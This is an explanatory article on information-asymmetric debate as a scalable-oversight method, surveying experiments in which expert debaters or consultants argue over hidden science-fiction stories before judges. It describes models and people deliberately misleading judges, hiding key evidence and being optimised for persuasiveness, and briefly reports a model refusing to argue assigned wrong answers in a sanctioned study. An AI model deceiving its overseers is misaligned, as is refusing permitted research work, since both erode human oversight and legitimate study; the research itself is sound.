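# Information-asymmetric debate: can argument help a weak judge oversee experts who know more?

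## Why hide the text from the judge, and how does the test work?

Information-asymmetric debate is an experimental method in AI safety research. Two debaters read a text and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, while a judge who has not read the text tries to pick the right answer. Researchers use it to study a problem they expect people to have with advanced AI systems, which is how to check an expert's answer without having the expert's knowledge.

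Patients and jurors have always faced a version of this problem, but with AI it also affects how developers build the systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Scalable oversight is the name for methods meant to let people, or weaker models, supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) want such methods to keep working after models reach broadly human-level performance, and even when a model is trying to mislead its supervisors.

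### The debate proposal

One candidate is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes as a game. Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the agents train by playing against each other. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and the agents are Alice and Bob. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans his way until Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but each agent had a reason to look for points that would help it win.

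The proposal rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can only do polynomial-time computation (roughly, computation that stays manageable as problems grow) can check one agent's answers to problems in the class NP. With two agents playing optimally against each other, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also covers perfect play in turn-limited Go. The agents do this by narrowing the dispute. For example, if Alice misstates how many primes lie below some huge number, she must also be wrong about the lower or the upper half of the range. Bob names the half, Alice gives counts for its two halves, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number,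 which the judge can test.

Bob has to know where the error is. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original framework assumes the honest debater can simulate exponentially many steps, and they give protocols that need only polynomially many. None of this mathematics settles whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when people judge arguments in ordinary language, which Irving and colleagues called an empirical question.

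Debate was hard to test in 2018 because few AI systems could outthink a human judge at anything worth debating. Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, so that greater knowledge stood in for greater reasoning ability. In a first trial, two search programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the two players chose the six pixels, the truthful player won against all nine possible false digits on 88.9% of the images. Neither player could misreport a pixel, which Irving and colleagues thought essential because debating the result of a coin flip is no use if the coin stays covered.

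### Building the test

To score the result, the experimenter has to know the right answer, even though the judge doesn't. Bowman and colleagues adopted an earlier design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the non-experts who must supervise it but less capable than the experts who grade the outcome. In their example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or the medical literature, and clinicians assess the results only at the end. If a question has a known answer, the experimenter can use that instead of the clinicians' assessment.

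In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues tried to make people non-experts by giving them five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. One of the five participants still got 89% right without help, against 49% for the other four, and the researchers dropped that person's data. A time limit doesn't reliably keep someone from learning what is in the text. Information-asymmetric debate is stricter because it takes the text away altogether.

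The texts come from QuALITY, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test reading comprehension over long passages. Freelance writers read a whole passage and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Five annotators then tried each question, with 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and another five seconds to answer. Three to five others read the passage without a time limit, answered the question, said whether it had a single clear answer, and marked the most tempting wrong option, the "best distractor". About half of the 6,737 questions count as hard, meaning that most of the hurried annotators got them wrong.

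Most of the evidence on information-asymmetric debate comes from two later studies. Michael and colleagues used human debaters, while Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models. Both teams started from the hard questions and kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly. They also filtered questions by how much of the passage readers thought an answer required, since a question that one sentence settles leaves little to argue about. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader found unambiguous. For their human judges, they also removed questions with options like "all of the above", which make no sense with two answers.

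These filters probably don't go far enough. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark that reuses 20 QuALITY stories, reports that extracted paragraphs are sufficient to solve most of the questions. Pang and colleagues' annotators thought only 26.1% of the hard questions needed a third of the passage or more. So the judge does lack information, but often only a few paragraphs' worth.

Both teams used science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. The stories averaged 6,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the human study and had a median length of about 7,000 in the other. Fiction suits the test because general knowledge helps judges so little with it. A judge might guess what a magazine article says about unemployment, but could hardly guess what a character in a story thought of a fictional bar. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges began 91% of the time by giving each answer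 a probability between 45% and 55%.

The judge chooses between two answers, the correct one and the best distractor, and each debater must defend one. In the original game, by contrast, the agents choose their own answers, may agree, and never have to lie. Making one debater defend the wrong answer lets the experimenter test whether the judge picks the correct one. In the human study, each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, so a full round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

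Software confirms that each quotation is verbatim and marks it for the judge. Khan and colleagues' version strips punctuation and capitals and looks for an exact match. They argue that without such a check, the debater defending the wrong answer could make up another story in which that answer is true, and the judge couldn't tell. The check covers only the wording, so a debater can still quote selectively or misread a genuine line. Bowman (2023) mentioned another limit in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on this line of research. If the debate runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can just read it.

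### What the comparisons isolate

A judge's accuracy in debate means little without two baselines for comparison. In the judge-alone baseline, the judge sees only the question and the two answers, which shows how much the wording of the answers helps the judge choose correctly. When the judge is a language model, this baseline also helps reveal whether the model remembers the story from its training data. In the full-text baseline, the judge may read the story, which gives an approximate ceiling on accuracy. This ceiling is below 100% because readers make mistakes and some questions are arguable. Pang and colleagues' readers reached 89.1% on the hard questions.

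Consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, isolates the effect of having an opponent. The judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for one of the two answers and has no opponent with a reason to object. The consultant may use twice as much argument and quotation per turn as a debater, so the judge can receive as much per round as in a debate.

The consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. If consultants defended the right answer 90% of the time, a judge who believed everything would score 90% without checking anything, and the score would measure the consultants' honesty. With an even split, a judge who always trusts or always distrusts the consultant scores 50%, so any higher score comes from the judge's ability to tell when the consultant is defending the right answer. The even split also means the judge starts with the same odds as in a debate.

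Michael and colleagues call consultancy a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, a non-expert deals with one unreliable expert. A model trained with RLHF may gradually start to mislead people, for example by telling them what they want to hear, whereas a consultant assigned the wrong side tries to mislead from the first turn. An actual assistant may well be right far more than half the time, so accuracy under consultancy is a poor estimate of how ordinary RLHF performs.

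### The alien ship

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of the difficulty a judge faces. In the story, an automated alien ship is carrying off a group of humans, and the judge must decide what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them.

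Both sides quote the machine's reply to a passenger named Kane, who asks why it should care if the passengers hurt themselves. It answers that its masters will be displeased. The correct side reads this as a plain statement of the ship's purpose, and adds that the machine gives in once Kane threatens to kill everyone and that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The wrong side stresses the plural "masters" and suggests that wanting captives undamaged is typical of bounty hunters. In the rebuttals, the wrong side accuses the correct side of hiding the masters' ill intent and quotes the phrase "like rabbits in a snare". The correct side answers with the machine's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

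A quotation checker would pass all of these excerpts. But the answer depends on there being no bounty hunters in the story, and no excerpt can show that. Someone with the text could search for the words, while a judge without it has to reason from the debate. The debater defending the wrong answer has the whole story and a strong incentive to quote a line about bounty hunters, but has not produced one. In consultancy, a judge facing the expert who defends the wrong answer might never hear that the line is missing.

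### Two studies in which arguments did not help

The judges in that experiment could look at the story, and so could those in an earlier one by much the same team, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). In the earlier study, 14 hired writers argued for assigned answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three supporting excerpts, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the full passage. They saw either the passage alone, the passage with the excerpts, or the passage with both the excerpts and the arguments. They did worst with the passage alone and best with the passage and excerpts, and adding the arguments brought no improvement.

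One possible reason was that the writers had worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument. The two-turn study therefore added rebuttals, written by ten writers. The 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group of 32, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. A "simple" incentive made abstaining worthwhile for a judge who was less than 60% sure, and a stricter one raised that threshold to 75%.

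Under the simple incentive, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments. With arguments they were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% once they had also read the rebuttals. The final judgments came out as follows:

| What the judges saw | Incentive | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and excerpts | Simple | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Passage, excerpts, arguments and rebuttals | Simple | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
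| Passage and excerpts | Stricter | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Passage, excerpts, arguments and rebuttals | Stricter | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference, though with 16 judges the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Judges in the no-argument condition still had the excerpts both sides had picked, and in the single-turn study those excerpts did help. The null result therefore applies only to what the debaters' prose added to quotations and a chance to skim.

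Michael and colleagues later found that debate beat consultancy by 84% to 74% on questions from the same dataset, and they offer three explanations for why their result differed from the earlier one. Judges who can skim the passage may learn more from it than from the debaters, and so give the arguments little attention. Debaters are under less pressure to avoid lies when the debate stops after one rebuttal than when another round is always possible. The earlier judges also could not ask questions.

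Their experiment changed all of these at once, along with the pool of debaters and the comparison condition, so it can't show which change mattered. Khan and colleagues' results are some evidence against the last two explanations, because debate beat consultancy in their study with the number of rounds fixed at three, and human judges did no better when they could question the debaters. Skimming is therefore the most likely of the three, but the evidence is indirect and comes from a study whose debaters were language models.

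## Does debate between skilled people help the judge?

Michael and colleagues used human debaters because they wanted the strongest debaters they could get. All 19 participants were New York University employees at the time. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. All of the undergraduates and three of the researchers had at least a year of competitive debating experience. The same people served as debaters and judges, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

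### How a session worked

A session began with the judge reading the question and giving each answer a probability. The two debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. The researchers came to prefer this after pilot debates, because a debater defending the wrong answer who spoke second could build a story around what the correct side had said. After the openings, the judge and the two debaters took turns. The judge saw the speeches only when both were ready, since debaters defending the wrong answer often took longer to write and the delay would have been a clue.

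On their turns, judges could ask questions, request a longer quotation or tell a debater what still needed proof. They also updated their probabilities, which the debaters could see, and decided whether to end the debate. In pilots where the debaters chose when to stop, debates often ended too early, because debaters arguing for the correct answer overestimated how strong their case looked to someone who hadn't read the story.

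To keep judges from dragging out a debate, their score includes a charge for time:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gives the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. The maximum score is 0, for a judge who is certain and right after the first round. Giving the correct answer 50% scores −1, and giving it 1% scores about −6.6. Judges earn the best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A debater's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives their answer, with no penalty for time, because otherwise a debater who expected to lose might argue badly to end the debate sooner. The scores determined leaderboard rankings and did not affect pay.

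Because each round carries a penalty of 0.05, a judge should continue when they expect to learn more than 0.05 bits from the next one. For example, a calibrated judge who is 90% confident is right 90% of the time, so their expected value of log₂(p) is 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or about −0.469. At 92% confidence it is about −0.402, a gain of 0.067, which is enough to justify another round. Going from 90% to 91% gains only about 0.033, which isn't enough.

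### Accuracy, length and confidence

The researchers collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. The judges were always human, but in some sessions GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters or consultant.

| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
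| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy is statistically significant (p = 0.04). Judge accuracy in human debate came within 8.5 percentage points of an estimated ceiling of 92.5%. The estimate comes from the debaters, who had read the stories and rated how defensible each official answer was. They called 10% of the answers toss-ups and another 3% probably or definitely wrong. The ceiling is only rough, since the two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right. A judge can also pick the official answer when it is false. In one debate about two doctors' specialties, the official answer was "unknown", although the story gives them as medicine and surgery. The judge chose "unknown" because the other side had so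 little evidence.

Debates were about two-thirds as long as consultancies and revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, against 5.8%). Consultants quoted slightly more per round than the two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to quote heavily because the judge has no reason to believe their unsupported claims. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent, who has read the same story, fails to refute it.

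Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge scored better than −1, the score for answering 50% at the start and stopping. Judges who were right 74% of the time scored below −1 because each extra round took 0.05 off their score and logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

Judges' confidence was also miscalibrated in debate, though less so. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right, with answers grouped by confidence into ten-percentage-point bands. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every condition. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

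### What an opponent adds

The researchers ran one question in all four conditions. In *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents, and the judge must decide why. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the distractor is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The wrong side can quote a good line from Pashkov, who tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

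In the human debate, the judge was at first 70% confident in the wrong answer. The debater arguing for the correct answer then quoted a line in which Pashkov plants an invoice he has stolen from the Cubans in a stolen car, and pointed out that this happens after the conversation the other side was relying on. The judge ended 99% confident in the correct answer. In the human consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer. The judge suspected that something was missing and asked what a dishonest debater might quote for the other answer. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' later arrest but never the planted invoice, and after eleven speeches the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

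The researchers picked this example because it worked out neatly, but the problem was common. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Occasionally a stubborn judge did get it. In *Muck Man*, convicts can shorten their sentences by becoming "changelings", with bodies altered for work on other planets. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer claimed that the main benefit was superhuman powers. The quotations carried position numbers, and the judge noticed a gap between two of them. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge got the answer right, but only after a long interrogation.

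Overall, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. If the sides were evenly split, the 74% average accuracy with human consultants implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer. The pattern reversed with GPT-4 consultants. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. Judges found that they could often spot GPT-4 arguing for the wrong answer by asking about the other answer or requesting a summary of the story. When it argued for the correct answer, there was no bad lie to catch, so judges were left with some doubt.

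GPT-4 was also a poor debater. The two sides together used 127 of the 500 characters they could quote per round, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition. Judges rated GPT-4 at 1.6 and the humans at 2.5 on a five-point scale for how well debaters engaged with each other's arguments.

A later project by the same group had the same problem. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots in which people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. GPT-4 Turbo argued in the first pilot and Claude 3 Opus in the second. Judges were right in 10 of 10 consultancies in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second, compared with 8 of 10 debates in each. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for a wrong answer if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and it sometimes switched sides on easy questions. The group dropped the project because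 testing whether judges can resist deception requires an expert that can deceive them.

### Would better debaters help the truth?

Michael and colleagues draw a more ambitious conclusion from the comparison with GPT-4. When skilled people replaced GPT-4, the weaker debater, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate but fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. If that trend is real, debate should become more useful as AI systems get better at arguing, and relying on a single expert should become more dangerous.

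The numbers alone only weakly support this claim. Neither GPT-4 condition differs significantly from either human one, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. As the researchers note, OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful and honest, which may have made it bad at lying whatever its other abilities. Khan and colleagues later tested the claim more directly by varying persuasiveness among language models.

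The error analysis gives some further support. The researchers tagged the causes of error in every human session where the judge chose wrongly, often finding more than one. In 46% of the debate errors, the correct-side debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. Better debaters would do this less often, whereas better wrong-side consultants would presumably be even harder to get evidence out of. Judges also missed a clear argument by the correct side in 38% of the debate errors. In 25%, they stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening, which a rule requiring a second round would prevent.

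But the percentages come from only 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so the 46% is 11 debates. The error analysis also covers only debates that the judge got wrong. The correct side lost all of these, so it's natural to find things it should have done better. In some of the debates that judges got right, the wrong side might have won with a better argument. Greater skill would remove those mistakes as well, and we can't tell from the error analysis which effect is larger.

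Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong strategies for arguing the wrong side, or given up too easily. At least one seems to have given up too easily. In a debate about an alien people called the Uxen, one of five human debates the researchers picked at random to publish, the wrong-side debater used the final speech to ask whether the judge had "considered voting for me because it would make me happy". Missed strategies are hard to spot in a transcript, since the reader has to invent the better argument and then guess whether it would have fooled the judge. In earlier debates between people, mostly about physics puzzles, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a wrong-side debater could make a long argument that both sides knew was flawed, though neither could confidently identify the faulty step. Such arguments weren't a significant problem in the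 story debates, but there the debaters could settle points of fact with quotations, and the debates contained much less of the difficult reasoning that can hide an error.

Greater skill could even make the correct side more honest. Judges were not told to punish lies, but they usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious one. In a debate about *Stalemate in Space*, the debater for the correct answer lied about who had killed a character, though a stronger debater might have won without lying. The opponent exposed the lie, and the judge ended up 99% confident in the wrong answer.

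Courts in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom rely on a similar idea, that the best evidence comes out when each side has an advocate trying as hard as the rules allow to win. Critics say that the more skilful lawyer can win a bad case, and that American prosecutors have more money and better access to evidence than the defence. Michael and colleagues think AI debate could avoid some of these problems, because the same model can argue both sides. However, two equally skilled advocates may still leave the judge with two distorted accounts. Some legal systems instead have a neutral magistrate investigate, but an AI magistrate would already have to be committed to finding the truth, which is what debate is supposed to achieve.

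### How firm is the ten-point difference?

The advantage of human debate over human consultancy is of borderline statistical significance. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the sample sizes runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. The researchers' test also treats the sessions as independent, although many shared a story or a judge. When they allowed for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.0487, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for a difference in length is much stronger, with p below 0.0001 for the number of rounds.

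Timing also makes debate and consultancy harder to compare. The researchers developed consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the pool of participants changed in the meantime. When regular feedback sessions started, participants were experienced at debate but still learning how to handle consultancy. Inexperienced judges would make consultancy look worse than it is, but inexperienced consultants would make it look better, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

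The size of debate's advantage also depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. If judges trusted consultants as much as they did here, consultancy would match debate's 84% accuracy once consultants argued for the correct answer about 86% of the time. In practice, people would probably trust such a consultant more, which would help when the consultant was right and hurt when it was wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in roughly this position in *Confirmation bias*. They told 192 participants that a model was right most of the time, and used questions on which it was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This gave no overall advantage, although it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

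Nearly all of the story judges began without an opinion, which won't always be true of people overseeing AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about a scientific or technological subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, individual judges' accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore helped people who had false beliefs to correct, although they were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

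## What happens when language models argue, and argue more persuasively?

Michael and colleagues expected debate to become more useful as debaters improved, but they had only people and GPT-4 to compare. Researchers can use language models as debaters of many strengths and have them debate hundreds of questions. Khan and colleagues did this between November 2023 and January 2024. They used GPT-4-Turbo, the most capable model they could get at the time, and several weaker ones.

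### How the model debates worked

Each debate lasted three rounds. The two debaters wrote at the same time and saw only what the other had written in earlier rounds. They had instructions to make an opening case, then criticise the opponent's argument, then defend their own. Their prompts differed only in the assigned answer. A special prompt for the wrong side, with tips on deception, tended to make the model admit that its answer was false.

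Each debater could write up to 150 words a round and a consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words in either case. Without these limits, a debater could have won by writing more, since the model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

In the static version, the judge read a finished transcript. In the interactive version, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. Consultancy always needs a questioner, so in static consultancy GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and a person then read the exchange and decided.

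To make debaters more persuasive, the researchers mainly used best-of-N sampling. With N set to 16, the debater writes 16 versions of its argument and another model, usually GPT-4-Turbo, picks one. This second model stands in for the judge and has not seen the story. It reads each version next to a placeholder in which the opponent merely insists on being right, and estimates the probability that the debater's answer is correct. The version that gets the highest probability goes into the debate. The procedure doesn't require knowing the true answer, so it would also work on questions that nobody can grade.

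### Measuring persuasiveness

A debater's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides, and the researchers averaged the results. They then converted win rates into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of the time:

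expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

For example, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, and Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had 79. (Claude 2.1 without selection was the zero point.) The exponent is (79 − 141)/400, or −0.155, and 10 to that power is about 0.70. The stronger debater should win 1/1.70 of the time, or about 59%.

Khan and colleagues recommend choosing prompts by the debater's Elo rating rather than by the judge's accuracy. Models assigned to defend the wrong answer sometimes conceded, which made the judge look very accurate without testing whether it could resist a false argument. Conceding lowers a debater's Elo rating, so choosing prompts by Elo discourages it.

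### How much debate helped

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 for every debater and consultant. The model judge in the table is also GPT-4-Turbo.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (judge-alone baseline) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story (full-text baseline) | 92.5% | Not measured |

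The model judge did no better than guessing when it had only the question and answers, so it probably didn't remember the stories from training. On the 47 questions in the human study, its accuracy was 48% with no help, 76% with debate and 92.5% with the story, so debate closed about 63% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. Consultancy closed only about 13%. On a larger set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues found that debate closed about 60% of the gap.

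The same calculation for people would give 97% with the 89% accuracy of Pang and colleagues' readers as the ceiling, but that ceiling is probably too low for the questions left after Khan and colleagues' filtering. The 60% baseline also came from a separate set of 24 questions.

It is less clear why GPT-4 debates helped here and not in the earlier study. Best-of-N can't be the whole explanation. Before the main test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with human judges, and the first used GPT-4 without selection or refinement. Judges of static debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time in every experiment, and debate beat consultancy whenever the researchers compared them. Better prompting is a plausible reason, since telling debaters to list possible quotations and prepare replies in a private scratchpad raised their Elo ratings considerably.

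### Why persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

To test the effect of persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four language models. The debaters used different amounts of best-of-N sampling and of revision, in which a model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it. The researchers rated the debaters in a tournament on 291 questions. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge found the right answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings.

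More persuasive debaters don't necessarily make the judge more accurate. When a debater faces its own copy, one copy always wins, so greater skill can't raise their overall win rate. The judge's accuracy is the win rate of the copy defending the correct answer. Khan and colleagues rated each debater separately for arguing the correct and the wrong side. By the Elo formula, a correct-side rating 100 points above the wrong-side rating means 64% accuracy, and 200 points above means 76%. If selection improved both sides equally, accuracy would stay the same. In the tournament, the gap grew as debaters became more persuasive because they improved more on the correct side.

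One likely reason is that the story usually contains better evidence for the correct answer, and a stronger debater is better at finding it. Stronger debaters did use more and longer verified quotations.

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that honesty training had left the models good at arguing for true answers but poor at arguing for false ones, so selection had more room to improve the false arguments.

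Part of the fall in accuracy is arithmetic, though. Suppose consultants convince the judge 90% of the time, averaged over both sides. Even if the judge believes every consultant who is right, it must also believe 80% of those who are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. Debate has no such limit, because the judge always has to reject one of the two debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. The 54% in the table therefore reflects the judge's tendency to agree as well as the consultants' skill.

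Some of the upward trend in debate reflects better models rather than selection for persuasiveness, because the choice of language model affected a debater's rating more than anything else. Selection did help within a single model, but its benefit levelled off after 16 versions. It also helped less when the GPT-4 base model, whose preferences differed from the judge's, did the selecting. This could matter for human oversight, because no exact copy of a human judge is available to do the selecting. Still, accuracy rose with debater strength when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates.

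The evidence on persuasiveness is thinner for human judges. In a separate experiment, people judged debates by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16, and were less accurate than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. But the two debaters produced very similar results despite being 139 Elo points apart, a bigger gap than between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Ratings based on model judges are evidently an imperfect guide to what persuades people.

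### The human judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges through an annotation company and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with other judges and how well they explained their decisions. The selection did not consider accuracy, because in the situation the experiment imitates, nobody would have the correct answers. The judges practised on easier questions with feedback, then answered the hard ones without it. In the final test, the judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

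Debate beat consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). The interactive result is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the smaller experiments before it also favored debate. As in the earlier human study, most of the errors under consultancy came from consultants arguing for the wrong answer.

Judges' confidence was also more informative after debates. They could state a confidence between 5% and 95%, and tended to be right more often than they claimed. Accuracy rose to 94% when the researchers kept only the 65% of static debates in which the judge was at least 75% confident. Combining up to six judgements of the same question, weighted by confidence, raised debate accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a freshly generated debate, so combining judgements may have corrected for poor debates as well as poor judging.

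The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgements and often found more than one cause. In 67% of the debate errors, the correct-side debater had chosen its quotations badly, sometimes repeating one it had already used when the story contained a decisive line. In 26% it hadn't answered its opponent properly, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. The main problem in consultancy was again hidden evidence, which the judge had failed to draw out of a wrong-side consultant in 74% of those errors.

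Being able to question the debaters didn't help human judges, and model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions. Extra rounds didn't help model judges either. In debates of up to six rounds, their accuracy was highest after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse. In consultancy, accuracy did improve with more rounds, perhaps because continued questioning made the judge less trusting.

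### Limits and replications

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters had more information than the judge but not necessarily more ability. In the main model experiment, GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge. People overseeing a much more capable system might face arguments they can't follow, and the debates did help weaker model judges less.

The debaters' training in honesty is a second limit. If it made them bad at defending false answers, some of the correct side's advantage may come from that training and not from any general advantage of truth. A model that had learned to deceive might narrow the gap. The researchers also improved the debaters only by choosing among arguments they already produced, whereas further training can teach a model to write new ones, including tricks that would almost never turn up in 16 attempts.

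Other experiments with hidden texts had similar results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate beat both consultancy and a judge working without the article, with judges from the Gemini, Gemma and GPT-3.5 families. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming used the original code for a small replication, running GPT-4 Turbo on 40 questions without best-of-N. The judge got 40% right alone, 82.5% after debate and 85% with the full story. Consultancy averaged 65% (Fleming's table gives 57.5%, but its separate results for correct and wrong consultants imply the higher figure). Forty questions are too few to show whether leaving out best-of-N made any difference.

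Khan's team also gave Michael and colleagues' human transcripts to a GPT-4 judge. It was more accurate, and agreed with the human judges much more often, on the debates than on the consultancies. But those debaters were writing for people, and someone who knew the judge was a language model might try very different tactics.

### Training models to win

In the first attempt to train debaters on hidden stories, Radhakrishnan (2023) did not find the same link between skill and accuracy. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes using reinforcement learning on models based on Claude 2. Each debater made one argument without seeing the other's. Training rewarded the winning argument and penalised the losing one by the same amount, which depended on how strongly the judge preferred the winner.

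The debaters' Elo ratings rose, and best-of-N raised them further. The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions also rose, from 73.1% to 77.7%. But this comparison averaged over debaters of different strengths and measured changes in the judge, which was learning from the correct answers at the same time. Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against the debaters' ratings and found no strong relationship. Accuracy also had less room to improve than in Khan and colleagues' experiment, because a judge that saw no arguments already got about 67% right.

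Arnesen and colleagues got a positive result the following year with a much smaller debater, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They first trained it on transcripts from the two main debate studies. Then they had it debate itself, writing two alternative speeches at each turn, and played out the debate from each. They trained it to favour whichever speech left the judge more confident in the debater's answer.

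The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human judgements. They did this partly because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before any consultant had been trained to persuade it. The new judge had no special training on the Llama debaters' arguments.

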